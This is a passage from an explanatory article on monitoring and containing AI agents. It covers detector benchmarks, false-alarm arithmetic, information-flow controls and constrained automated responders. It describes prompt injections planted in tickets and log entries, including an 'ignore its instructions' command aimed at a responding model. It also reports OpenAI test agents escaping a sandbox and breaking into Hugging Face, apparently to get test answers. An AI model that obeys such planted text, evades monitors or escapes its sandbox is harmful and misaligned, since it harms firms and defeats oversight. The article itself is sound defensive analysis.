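Uber's detector uses much more information. Li and colleagues built it to process the sessions that the company's sensor collects, and split the work into two stages to save money. In the first, GPT-4o reads each session with a fixed prompt and dismisses only those that seem clearly harmless. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest as an analyst might.

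The second model can call three tools of its own. One retrieves the source code of an MCP tool, which shows what the tool does regardless of its name. Another retrieves notes on known attacks. The third retrieves company policy and checks whether an action breaks it. The model chooses which to use, so a simple file read may need only a policy check.

Some of the attack notes come from a separate system that tests attacks before deployment. One agent invents variations on known attacks, another runs them in an isolated environment, and a third writes up the most useful ones. The system scores each variation by multiplying how far the attack gets, how natural it looks and how much damage it could do, with slightly more weight on damage. High-scoring variations become the basis for the next generation.

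Li and colleagues recognise that attackers may try to influence the detector's models, so they keep prompt and model versions fixed and repeat their tests before any update. These precautions should catch an update that makes the detector worse, but they don't prevent a planted message from causing the second model to misclassify a theft as routine maintenance.

### How well did Uber's detector work?

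To test ADR, Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks that use 133 MCP servers. Of the tasks, 42 are attacks and 260 are harmless. The attacks cover 17 techniques, and some breach company policy without malicious intent. The researchers also tested ADR on AgentDojo, with 38 attacks and 55 harmless tasks.

They compared ADR with three other systems, ALRPHFS, GuardAgent and LlamaFirewall. ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and sends doubtful cases to Claude Sonnet 4. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check behaviour against 47 security policies. The costs and times in the table are averages per task on ADR-Bench.

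| System | ADR-Bench: attacks caught (of 42) | ADR-Bench: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

ADR did best on both tests. On ADR-Bench, LlamaFirewall was barely better than guessing, since it flagged 19% of attacks and 15% of harmless tasks. Running ADR on 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240 on average, which a large company can easily afford. Its 18.5-second delay also matters little when the sensor collects sessions only once an hour.

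The comparison has several weaknesses. Uber's team built ADR, designed ADR-Bench and adapted the rival systems to run on it. The benchmark and the notes that ADR's second model consults are both organised by attack technique, which probably helps ADR more than its rivals. Li and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as using a different Meta model, Llama Guard, to classify prompts, and don't mention AlignmentCheck, so they may have tested a weaker configuration than Meta intended. The models are also old, and a firm building the same system today would use newer ones with different error rates.

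ADR's recall of 67% hides large differences between kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Example | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Security control bypass | A malicious tool takes the place of a trusted one | 5 of 5 |
| Operational impact | The agent uses up a system's resources | 4 of 4 |
| Initial access and execution | A document contains a prompt injection | 13 of 19 |
| Reasoning and data manipulation | Someone plants false data for the agent to use | 5 of 9 |
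| Permission abuse | The agent uses access that its task doesn't require | 1 of 5 |

The poor result on permission abuse is plausible, because the agent is allowed to take each action and may even have a related task. This misuse is also the hardest for account-based tools to detect. But five attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate. A detector that catches half of such attacks on average would catch at most one out of five about 19% of the time.

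### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues also ran ADR without each of its main parts, to see what each contributed. They published the results as recall and F1 scores. These can be converted back into counts, which are easier to judge:

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| No first stage | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| No source code | 24 of 42 | 5 |
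| No attack notes | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| No policy check | 27 of 40 | 0 |

Some of the published scores are possible only if the run included 40 or 41 attacks, so one or two attacks seem to be missing from those runs. Small differences between scores are therefore meaningless. Li and colleagues report that recall fell slightly further without source code (to 57.1%) than without the attack notes (to 58.5%), but ADR caught 24 attacks in both cases. Without source code, ADR also raised five false alarms, which suggests that reading a tool's code helps the model clear harmless sessions too. The policy check made no visible difference.

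The first stage has the clearest trade-off. Li and colleagues designed it to let almost no attacks through, yet ADR caught five more attacks without it. Sending everything to the second model raised the average cost from $0.024 to $0.031 per session, or an extra $70 a day for 10,000 sessions. That is a small price for catching more attacks, but two false alarms in 260 harmless tasks would mean about 77 a day at Uber's volume, and an analyst would have to look at each of them.

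### Ten attacks in 10,000 sessions

The number of false alarms depends mainly on the number of harmless sessions. Axelsson illustrated the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because 1% of healthy people also test positive, and they far outnumber the people who are sick.

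For a detector, let *I* mean that a session is an attack and *A* mean that the detector raises an alert. The precision is then

P(I | A) = P(I) × recall / [P(I) × recall + (1 − P(I)) × false positive rate]

Suppose that 10 of Uber's 10,000 daily sessions were hostile. The number is invented, since Uber has published no such figure. On AgentDojo, ADR caught every attack and raised 3 false alarms in 55 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 5.45%. At the same rates, it would catch all 10 attacks each day and raise

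9,990 × 3/55 ≈ 545 false alarms

Fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need more than 46 hours to review one day's alerts.

The ADR-Bench results are more hopeful, with no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but that is too few tasks to show that the false positive rate is close to zero. If the true rate were about 1.15%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would still be (1 − 0.0115)²⁶⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.15%, or about 115 false alarms a day. With a recall of 67%, ADR would catch six or seven of the ten attacks, so at that false positive rate perhaps one alert in eighteen would be right.

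The false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 1,500 for half the alerts to be right. To show this at 95% confidence, researchers would need about 4,500 harmless sessions with no false alarms, more than 17 times as many harmless sessions as ADR-Bench contains.

Axelsson reached a similar conclusion about the intrusion detectors of his time. He imagined a small office whose computers produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be right. He doubted that the problem would ease, because faster computers would produce more records without a proportional rise in attacks. Agents probably make the problem worse, since one employee can start dozens of sessions a day.

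### Newer detectors and an outside test

The harmless test sets of newer systems are even smaller. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) presents a defence called ReDiR that caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks. By the same calculation, its true rate of unnecessary refusals could be as high as 5.8%. A rival system, MAGE, stopped 3 of 10 harmless database tasks but none of the 20 that involved files.

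*Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) reports that its system let through 37 of 38 harmless cases without asking a person. Three of the systems in the comparison sent every harmless case to a person for review, which would be unworkable for a firm with 10,000 sessions a day.

Abbasi and colleagues, who didn't build AlignmentCheck, tested it with two models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Unlike the trained detectors, AlignmentCheck worked on AgentDojo without having seen it before. With either model, it ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one about 93% of the time. This supports the idea that comparing actions with the request is closer to what analysts need than comparing sessions with past attacks.

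Good ranking did not produce usable alerts, however. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%, a large improvement. But on AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the harmless sessions are designed to look suspicious, Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, more than Llama did. Applied to 10,000 sessions with 10 attacks, these rates give:

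| Detector and test | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, AgentDojo | 10 | 545 | 1.8% |
| ADR, ADR-Bench (worst case at 95% confidence) | 6.7 | 115 | 5.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 9.0 | 1,728 | 0.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 8.8 | 380 | 2.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 8.7 | 3,127 | 0.3% |

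In the rows for Sonnet 5.5, the choice of harmless sessions can change the number of false alarms eightfold, even with the same detector and model. Li and colleagues' rates for ADR might change as much on another company's sessions. A firm therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own agents before relying on the alerts, rather than take it from a published test.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on recorded sessions and without the rest of LlamaFirewall, so a full installation may perform better or worse. Meta had also used AgentDojo to evaluate AlignmentCheck, so the AgentDojo results may be too favourable. The recordings come from older agents, and those of successful attacks come mostly from GPT-4o. A newer agent might resist those attacks and be vulnerable only to subtler ones.

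### What Uber's analysts found

Uber also reports that, in everyday use, its analysts labelled 34% of ADR's alerts as true, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false. The true but non-malicious alerts came mainly from Uber's own security testers, who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Most of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as when an agent analysed a large codebase.

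These figures are far better than the base-rate calculation would suggest, probably mainly because most of the true alerts concerned exposed credentials, which are common. A developer who pastes a password into a prompt creates a real incident without any attacker. Li and colleagues say that other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare. The 34% is therefore weak evidence of ADR's precision on hijacked agents, which could be much lower. Li and colleagues also tuned the system in production to keep false alarms manageable, which probably made it miss more attacks.

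The gap between no false alarms on ADR-Bench and 49% in production may come from the benchmark's harmless tasks. The team used GPT-4 to write new ones from existing examples, and these are likely to be tidier than a developer's real work on an old codebase. Li and colleagues object that many of the production alerts labelled false were cautious referrals of difficult sessions, which aren't equivalent to benchmark errors. This is a fair point about measuring the detector, but an analyst still had to open and clear each of those sessions.

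Axelsson thought people would stop trusting a detector at about this level. He had no studies of security analysts, so he relied on research into control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators there would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Uber's analysts may be more patient, since a third of their alerts lead to something they can fix, such as a password that needs changing. But there were soon too many true alerts about credentials to review by hand, and Uber had to automate part of the response.

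The production labels also don't show how many attacks ADR missed, because analysts labelled only the sessions it flagged. Checking a sample of the unflagged sessions would rarely reveal a missed attack. If ADR missed three of ten attacks in a day and left about 9,900 sessions unflagged, an analyst who read 100 of those sessions at random would have only a 3% chance of finding any of the three.

Staged attacks are more useful because the security team knows how many it has carried out, so it can calculate its detector's recall on them. ADR detected one in which Uber's testers added a command tool to an assistant and told the assistant to run a malicious program as a "sandbox" test. It also flagged the prompt injection, the credential access and the outgoing transfer in Uber's copy of the Jira attack. Li and colleagues don't say how many staged attacks ADR missed.

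## What rules should an agent be held to, and who or what should stop it?

Even a perfectly accurate detector can't prevent credential theft if it runs after the agent has sent the credentials. To prevent the theft, a program between the agent and its tools has to check each action against rules and refuse prohibited ones before they take effect.

Suppose the refund agent can also issue refunds of up to €500. Paul asks it why a customer's refund is late, and a planted line in the ticket tells the agent to pay €480 to the account given there. The agent pays. Three kinds of policy apply to the payment:

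| Policy | What it decides | Result for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether an account may use a file or function | Allowed, because the agent may issue refunds up to €500 |
| Content | Whether certain data may leave the firm | Allowed, because the bank receives an amount and an account number, as with any refund |
| Task scope | Whether the user's request calls for the action | Not allowed, because Paul asked only for an explanation |

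The access and content policies both work as intended here, but they don't prevent the loss of the money. An administrator writes an access policy to cover everything the agent may ever need to do, so it nearly always allows more than a single task requires. A content policy covers only information, so it doesn't stop a payment or a table deletion that does harm without revealing anything. The ticket theft can also pass both policies if the agent encodes the keys before sending them.

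A firm can sometimes limit an agent's access to what its task requires. Paul's question requires only reading, so the agent program could start the session with a token that can't issue refunds. This works when the type of request determines which tools the agent needs, but not if Paul tells the agent to sort out the ticket, because that might well include a refund.

### A rule about a session

A conventional SIEM rule for the ticket theft might look like this:

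```
IF   a program opens ~/.aws/credentials
AND  the same laptop contacts a domain new to the firm within 5 minutes
THEN raise an alert
```

Ordinary deployments and browsing would often trigger it. An agent-aware version can use the session's records to add the missing connection:

```
FOR each agent session:

  AFTER each tool result:
     IF an outsider could have written it:  session.untrusted = true
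     IF it contains a secret:               session.secret = true

  BEFORE each outbound connection:
     IF   session.untrusted
     AND  session.secret
     AND  the destination is not on the approved list
     THEN block the connection
          alert with the user's prompt and the results that set the flags
```

The developer's own browsing no longer matters, because it isn't part of the session. The order in which the assistant reads the ticket and the secret doesn't matter either, since a secret it read earlier is still in its context when the ticket arrives. The analyst also gets the evidence with the alert, so she doesn't have to search for the ticket.

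The rule still has gaps. One session could copy the keys into a project file, and another could send that file without setting either flag. A script the agent launches could also make the connection without a tool call, so the program that enforces the rule has to control network traffic too.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write a similar rule in a single line of Datalog, a language for database queries:

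```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE keeps a graph of which events could have influenced which. One rule blocks an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and a secret. Further rules apply the last two conditions recursively, so an action that depends on a tainted message is tainted too. The graph is most useful when several agents work on a task, because one agent's bad ticket needn't taint another agent that never received anything from the first. For a single agent whose model sees its whole history, the graph and the session flags would often give the same result.

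### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to the data itself, so they can also follow a secret from one session to another. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976, eleven years before her intrusion-detection model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. In the ticket case, the method would work like this:

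1. Each piece of data gets a trust label and a secrecy label. The developer's request is trusted. The ticket is untrusted, because an outsider could have written it. Only the developer may read the credentials file.

2. Anything made from several pieces of data inherits their restrictions. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For data *z* made from *x* and *y*,

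   readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Once the assistant has read the ticket and the credentials, its whole context is untrusted and only the developer may read it.

3. Before each tool call, a fixed program checks the labels. An action with consequences may go ahead only if everything behind it is trusted. Data may leave only if every recipient may read it. The request to the attacker's website fails both checks.

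The result doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the attack. An encoded ticket about waffles gets the same label as a plain demand for passwords because outsiders can write either one.

A simple agent under these rules could do very little after reading one outside email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the model that plans the work. If the developer asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of the ticket, the planning model receives only a name for the ticket, such as `#ticket_1`. It passes that name to a second model, which has no tools, and then sends the colleague whatever the second model writes. The planning model's context remains trusted. If the task requires information from the ticket, the planning model can get an answer limited to yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost no room for an instruction.

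The planted text can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that someone watching the sequence of tool calls may learn a little from the agent's choices, even when no secret text gets out.

### The cost in lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21. Neither carried out any with the checks on, so the protection comes from the checks, and hiding data from the model mainly lets the agent finish tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

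These zeros reflect a manual review, in which the researchers reclassified three attacks that AgentDojo's scoring had counted as successes against FIDES with checks. The researchers also labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. A firm doesn't know in advance where an attack will arrive, so it must either label more data as untrusted, which means the agent completes fewer tasks, or risk missing a field.

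The share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows the cost:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden items. OpenAI's o1 did better, and current models would probably do better still. But no model can complete a task that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The checks can't distinguish a bill that the user wants to pay from one that an attacker planted. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the agent's next step depends on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A firm could therefore expect to lose far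 fewer tasks in some departments than in others.

Long sessions make the problem worse because restrictions accumulate and nothing removes them, which is known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of label creep in groups of agents, run without any language models. Dividing a task among more agents kept more of the work free of sensitive labels, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. Direct links between agents also helped, because messages didn't have to pass through an intermediate agent and add their labels to it. But if every agent is linked to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so somebody eventually has to decide that a label can be removed.

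### Asking a person

That decision usually falls to the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the table above compares the wrong things, because agents without information-flow control already stop to ask for approval before most actions with consequences. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed 48 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. With label checks, it completed just as many tasks with 32 approvals, because it had to ask only about actions that failed a check. FIDES needed 19 approvals.

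The paper's own system, Prudentia, gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so it can avoid actions that would fail. Prudentia completed 59% of the tasks with no approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action. For an email that lists ten tasks, the agent would ask once rather than ten times, but one careless click could then allow ten harmful actions. Kolluri and colleagues' comparison assumes that people always decide correctly, even though the reason for reducing approvals is that people make mistakes when they are tired.

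An attacker may deliberately tire human reviewers by making an agent ask for approval over and over. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) finds that human approval helps only behind a fixed policy engine, and that people make worse decisions when they are sent too many cases. It proposes a fixed limit on approval requests to contain this spamming.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

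Labels don't show whether an action fits the user's request. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control won't catch an agent that misunderstands its task or invents a fact. If Paul asks about one customer and the agent mistakenly refunds another, all the data that led to the refund may be labeled trusted. A second model could be used to detect the mistake by comparing the refund with Paul's question.

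The trouble with relying on that model to stop attacks is that attackers can try again. Suppose it stops 90% of hostile attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A fixed engine blocks the same forbidden action every time. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, repeated attacks almost always defeat model-based guards eventually, whereas their success against a sound fixed engine levels off at what the policy permits. Most attacks that get through manipulate the agent without breaking the rules, such as a planted review that persuades a purchasing agent to recommend a bad supplier.

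Some researchers nevertheless let models decide on access. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of models to check a request's identity and certificates and look for signs of attack. Its reported accuracy in a laboratory setup is 95%, but a session may need dozens of decisions. If a session had 28 tool calls and each decision had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 28 right would be about 24% (0.95²⁸).

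A fixed engine should therefore have the power to block actions, while a model's judgement of scope should mostly lead to an alert or a question to the user. But a fixed engine will enforce a badly written rule as consistently as a good one, and Palumbo and colleagues exclude that case from FORGE's guarantee. They also assume that the records the engine receives are accurate, which many current agent logs may not be.

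### Why Uber's credential hook works

Uber's hook for credentials shows how well a fixed check can work on a suitable problem. It runs before Cursor or Claude Code sends a prompt, and blocks the prompt if it appears to contain a secret. Li and colleagues combine two tests. One looks for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix and length of an AWS key. The other measures how random the text is, usually with a quantity called entropy:

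H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up by character *i*. A placeholder of twenty x's has an entropy of 0 bits per character, while a string of twenty different characters has about 4.3. Real keys are close to random, so requiring a minimum entropy filters out many placeholders that fit a pattern.

Over hundreds of thousands of sessions, the hook flagged 212 different strings, of which 206 were real credentials. Its precision of 97.2% was far higher than that of Uber's language-model detector in production. The figures don't show how many credentials the hook missed.

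The hook works because it can recognise a secret from its text. An AWS key looks the same regardless of who pastes it or why, and it hardly ever belongs in a prompt. But you can't tell an action's purpose from its text. The command that opens a credentials file is the same whether the assistant is helping a developer with a deployment or following malicious instructions in a ticket, so no pattern in the command can separate the two. Li and colleagues also find that simple checks fail when the answer depends on company policy, earlier events or what a tool does.

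For the same reason, the hook would probably not have prevented the ticket theft. The developer's prompt asked only for a summary and contained no secret.

### What can be stopped?

When a harmful action gets past the rules, the security team has to stop the agent. It has several choices:

| What to stop | What may keep running | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Scripts it launched separately; work on remote servers | Other sessions in the same program; unsaved work |
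| One session | Other sessions; scheduled jobs; sub-agents elsewhere | The current task |
| The agent's credential | Tokens it has already obtained; actions in a user's own session | Everyone's work with that agent |
| A delegated token | Tokens that sub-agents obtained with it; the agent's work for other people | One person's tasks at one service |
| A tool server | The agent's built-in tools; other routes to the same data | Every agent and person using that server |
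| The user's account | Agents with their own identity; perhaps sessions already open | All of that person's work |

In the ticket theft case, stopping the session is a sensible start, because it interrupts only one task and prevents the assistant from sending anything more. But the attacker already has the keys, so the firm must also cancel them at AWS. Locking the developer's account would stop her working and leave the stolen keys valid.

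Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause damage. If the refund agent has paid a customer but hasn't yet marked the ticket as settled, the next agent to read the ticket may pay again. Pausing an agent is often safer than killing it, because an analyst can then see what the agent has finished and either resume or undo the work.

### How a cancellation reaches other services

Cancelling a token in one place may not stop it working elsewhere. Many access tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, so the payments application can check them without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but if an administrator revokes Paul's delegated token there, the payments application will keep accepting it until it expires.

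The simplest remedy is to give tokens a short lifetime. If a token lasts an hour and is revoked at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. The thief who exported Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes, so even ten minutes would have been more than enough.

The payments application could instead check a token with the authorization server every time it receives one. Revocation then takes effect at once, but every request takes longer, and an outage at the authorization server blocks them all.

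Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, services subscribe in advance to a stream of security events from the authorization server. When an administrator ends Paul's session, the server sends each subscriber a signed message that identifies Paul and the event. The payments application checks the signature and closes his session. If the message identifies only Paul, the application may cut off both him and every agent that works for him. To stop just the refund agent, the server and the application both need to recognise an identifier for the agent or its session.

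If a sub-agent exchanges Paul's delegated token for a new one under the token exchange standard, the new token doesn't automatically stop working when Paul's does. The authorization server has to track which tokens came from which and revoke them together.

A firm can avoid some of this by putting a gateway in front of its services. Roy and colleagues route all traffic through one, which keeps checking each session after admitting it and can cut it off. A gateway doesn't help with services that the agent can reach another way.

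### Speed against wrongful interruption

An analyst who takes ten minutes to open an alert can't stop a two-minute theft. An automatic response can act in time, but it will also act on false alarms. If Uber had killed a session at every production alert, about half of the killed sessions would have been harmless, and many of those would have been the long, complicated ones that are hardest to restart.

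Responses that are easy to reverse are the best candidates for automation. If an alert is wrong, holding one outbound request for review delays a developer by a few minutes. Disabling a shared tool server could stop hundreds of people from working, so a person should normally decide that. Microsoft and other vendors also offer a mode that only records what a new rule would have blocked, so firms can count its mistakes before enforcing it.

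Some firms want a language model to choose the response to an alert, because a model can read the alert and its surrounding logs in seconds. But attackers write part of those logs. Anyone can type a sentence into the username box of a login page, and the server will record it as a failed login. An attacker could type a command for the responding model to ignore its instructions and block the firm's own payment server.

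*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests put misleading entries into a system's telemetry and steered the agents running the system into compromising it. Cleaning the telemetry with a method that accounted for its structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

### A responder with a short list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some hostile text will get through, and limits what a misled model can do. The model can only choose from six actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script prepared in advance. It also supplies the target, such as the address to block, but it can't write commands.

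Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form (for example, that an address is formatted as one). It inserts the target into a fixed command for Linux, Windows or macOS, and checks the finished command for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who fully controls the model could still choose a bad action or target, but couldn't invent a new command.

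A separate filter, built with the free toolkit NeMo Guardrails, checks log text before it reaches the model. The researchers tested it on 200 hostile texts hidden in log entries and 1,000 harmless log lines. Without the filter, the model recognised 25% of the hostile texts. The filter caught 94.5% and wrongly blocked one harmless line. The hostile texts came from public collections of requests for harmful content, so they don't closely resemble an attempt to make a responder block the wrong server. The filter also missed 11 of the 200, and an attacker can write as many log entries as they like.

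The filter also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on the researchers' computer. That delay is acceptable for a response that an analyst will approve, but far too long for checking every tool call. Putting a small, fast model in front of the filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the hostile texts.

In a live test with 54 alerts from three kinds of attack, the model proposed 41 actions. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 proposals were correctly to block the attacker's address. The model did much worse on the other two. When the attacker opened a remote command line, the model proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field. When the attacker used a valid account, the model proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

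Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the design kept both mistakes from causing harm. The mistakes couldn't have caused harm in this test, though, because every action required manual approval and the researchers dispatched none. They say the format check would have rejected the misidentified process because the target didn't look like a process number. But if the wrong field had contained a number, the check would have accepted it, and the system could have killed a harmless program.

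The proposals to block an address were valid actions with correctly formed targets, so the checks would have let them through. The attacker could then have logged in to the same account from another address.

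## What did monitoring catch when agents broke into real systems?

Most attacks that detectors have faced so far were staged, so the detectors' designers knew where to look. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

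As a victim of the attack, Hugging Face had records of activity such as processes, logins and network connections. OpenAI ran the agents, so it could in principle also record their instructions, reasoning and tool calls.

### Five days in July

OpenAI based its test on ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking tasks, and reduced the models' usual refusals to measure what they could do. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a server that supplied software packages. They got out through a flaw in that server, took over an outside computer and used it to attack Hugging Face. They had apparently inferred that the company might store the test's answers.

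Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a much longer reconstruction, followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its main figures in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

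The actions were not spread evenly. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up communications |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
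| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents spent only about two and a half of these days inside Hugging Face. They entered through the system that processes users' datasets, collected credentials there and moved on to other groups of servers. About thirteen hours after they first ran code inside the company, they had administrator rights on several of those groups. noze gives the time as 22:43 UTC on Saturday.

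The agents did little damage for intruders with so much access. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to contain answers to hacking tests. They also gained permission to change internal source code, but ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that fixed policies, which apply whether or not anyone is watching, blocked their attempts to use it.

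### The software noticed before the staff did

The July disclosure presents detection as a success. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry. The company says it detected the break-in by correlating those signals.

Summaries of the later report describe the monitoring less favourably. According to ZenML, several layers of monitoring produced signals, including the SIEM and tools that watch running programs. An AI-based security agent connected them and recognised an attack, but the system misjudged its severity and did not alert the on-call staff. Hatagale gives the same account and describes the failure as an escalation bug rather than a gap in detection.

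noze disagrees on one point. It says that correlation itself was missing, so the signals never formed a single picture while the attack was under way. ZenML and Hatagale's version is more likely, because it fits the company's first statement as well as the later admission. noze may be describing the practical result, since a correct alert that sits unread gives the staff no picture either. All three agree that the severity should have been higher.

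The usual measures of a detector don't capture this kind of failure. A benchmark would count the attack as caught because the software raised an alert, even if nobody read it in time to act. The detector's measured recall can therefore be much higher than the share of attacks for which someone reads an alert in time.

### When did a person find out?

Neither the disclosure nor the three summaries say when an alert reached a person, but the staff probably first learned of the attack on Monday. The disclosure, published on Thursday, says that Hugging Face detected the intrusion "earlier this week". noze reports that the agents' last action came after the security team had cut network access, so someone was responding by 14:14 UTC on Monday.

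If so, the agents had already carried out most of their work:

(3,779 + 1,135 + 7,677 + 3,892) / 17,613 ≈ 94%

They had also held administrator rights for more than a day, having gained them 39 and a half hours before their last action.

The weekend may have made the delay worse. Hugging Face announced that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. On the Saturday, the agents averaged 5.3 recorded actions a minute, so even a ten-minute delay would have allowed about 53 more. But the agents took thirteen hours to gain administrator rights, so a page in the first few hours would have left responders most of that time to act.

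Faster paging helps only if the system rates the alert correctly, and in this case it did not. ZenML says Hugging Face also added critical alerts for certain patterns of behaviour and tools that flag a token used from an unexpected place. The token tools address the problem Cloudflare's investigators faced after the Drift thefts, when a thief held a valid credential. Hugging Face also gave each group of servers separate credentials and replaced any credentials the agents might have seen.

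### Adding up weak signals

The severity was hard to judge partly because most of the agents' actions achieved nothing. Hatagale counts 56 actions that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. Rob T. Lee co-wrote a review of the incident with other security executives. Writing for SANS, a security training organisation, he says the early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too minor to trigger escalation.

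Lowering the threshold for every probe would flood the staff with alerts. A better rule would count the minor alerts around one system. Suppose that a service normally produces four an hour for harmless reasons. If they occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in an hour is

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ e⁻⁴ 4ᵏ / k!, summed from k = 20 upwards, ≈ 1 in 100 million

The 20 alerts together would justify waking someone, even though each could be trivial on its own. But real alerts aren't independent, because one faulty software update can set off 20 at once. The rule would therefore produce far more false alarms than the formula implies, but probably still far fewer than paging someone for every probe.

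The rule's effectiveness also depends on whether it counts requests by source or by target. The agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes, so the count for each source could stay low, as with the refund agent's 40 sub-agents. The count for each target, such as a dataset processor or credential store, would keep rising whichever sandbox the requests came from.

Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers. An intruding agent can't easily tell a decoy from the real thing, and no legitimate job needs one, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an attack. The false positive rate should therefore be close to zero, which avoids much of the base-rate problem, though Lee gives no measurements. A firm's own coding agents might open a decoy file while searching a folder, so an alert triggered by an attempt to log in with the fake credential would be safer than one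 triggered when a program reads it.

### Rebuilding the timeline with language models

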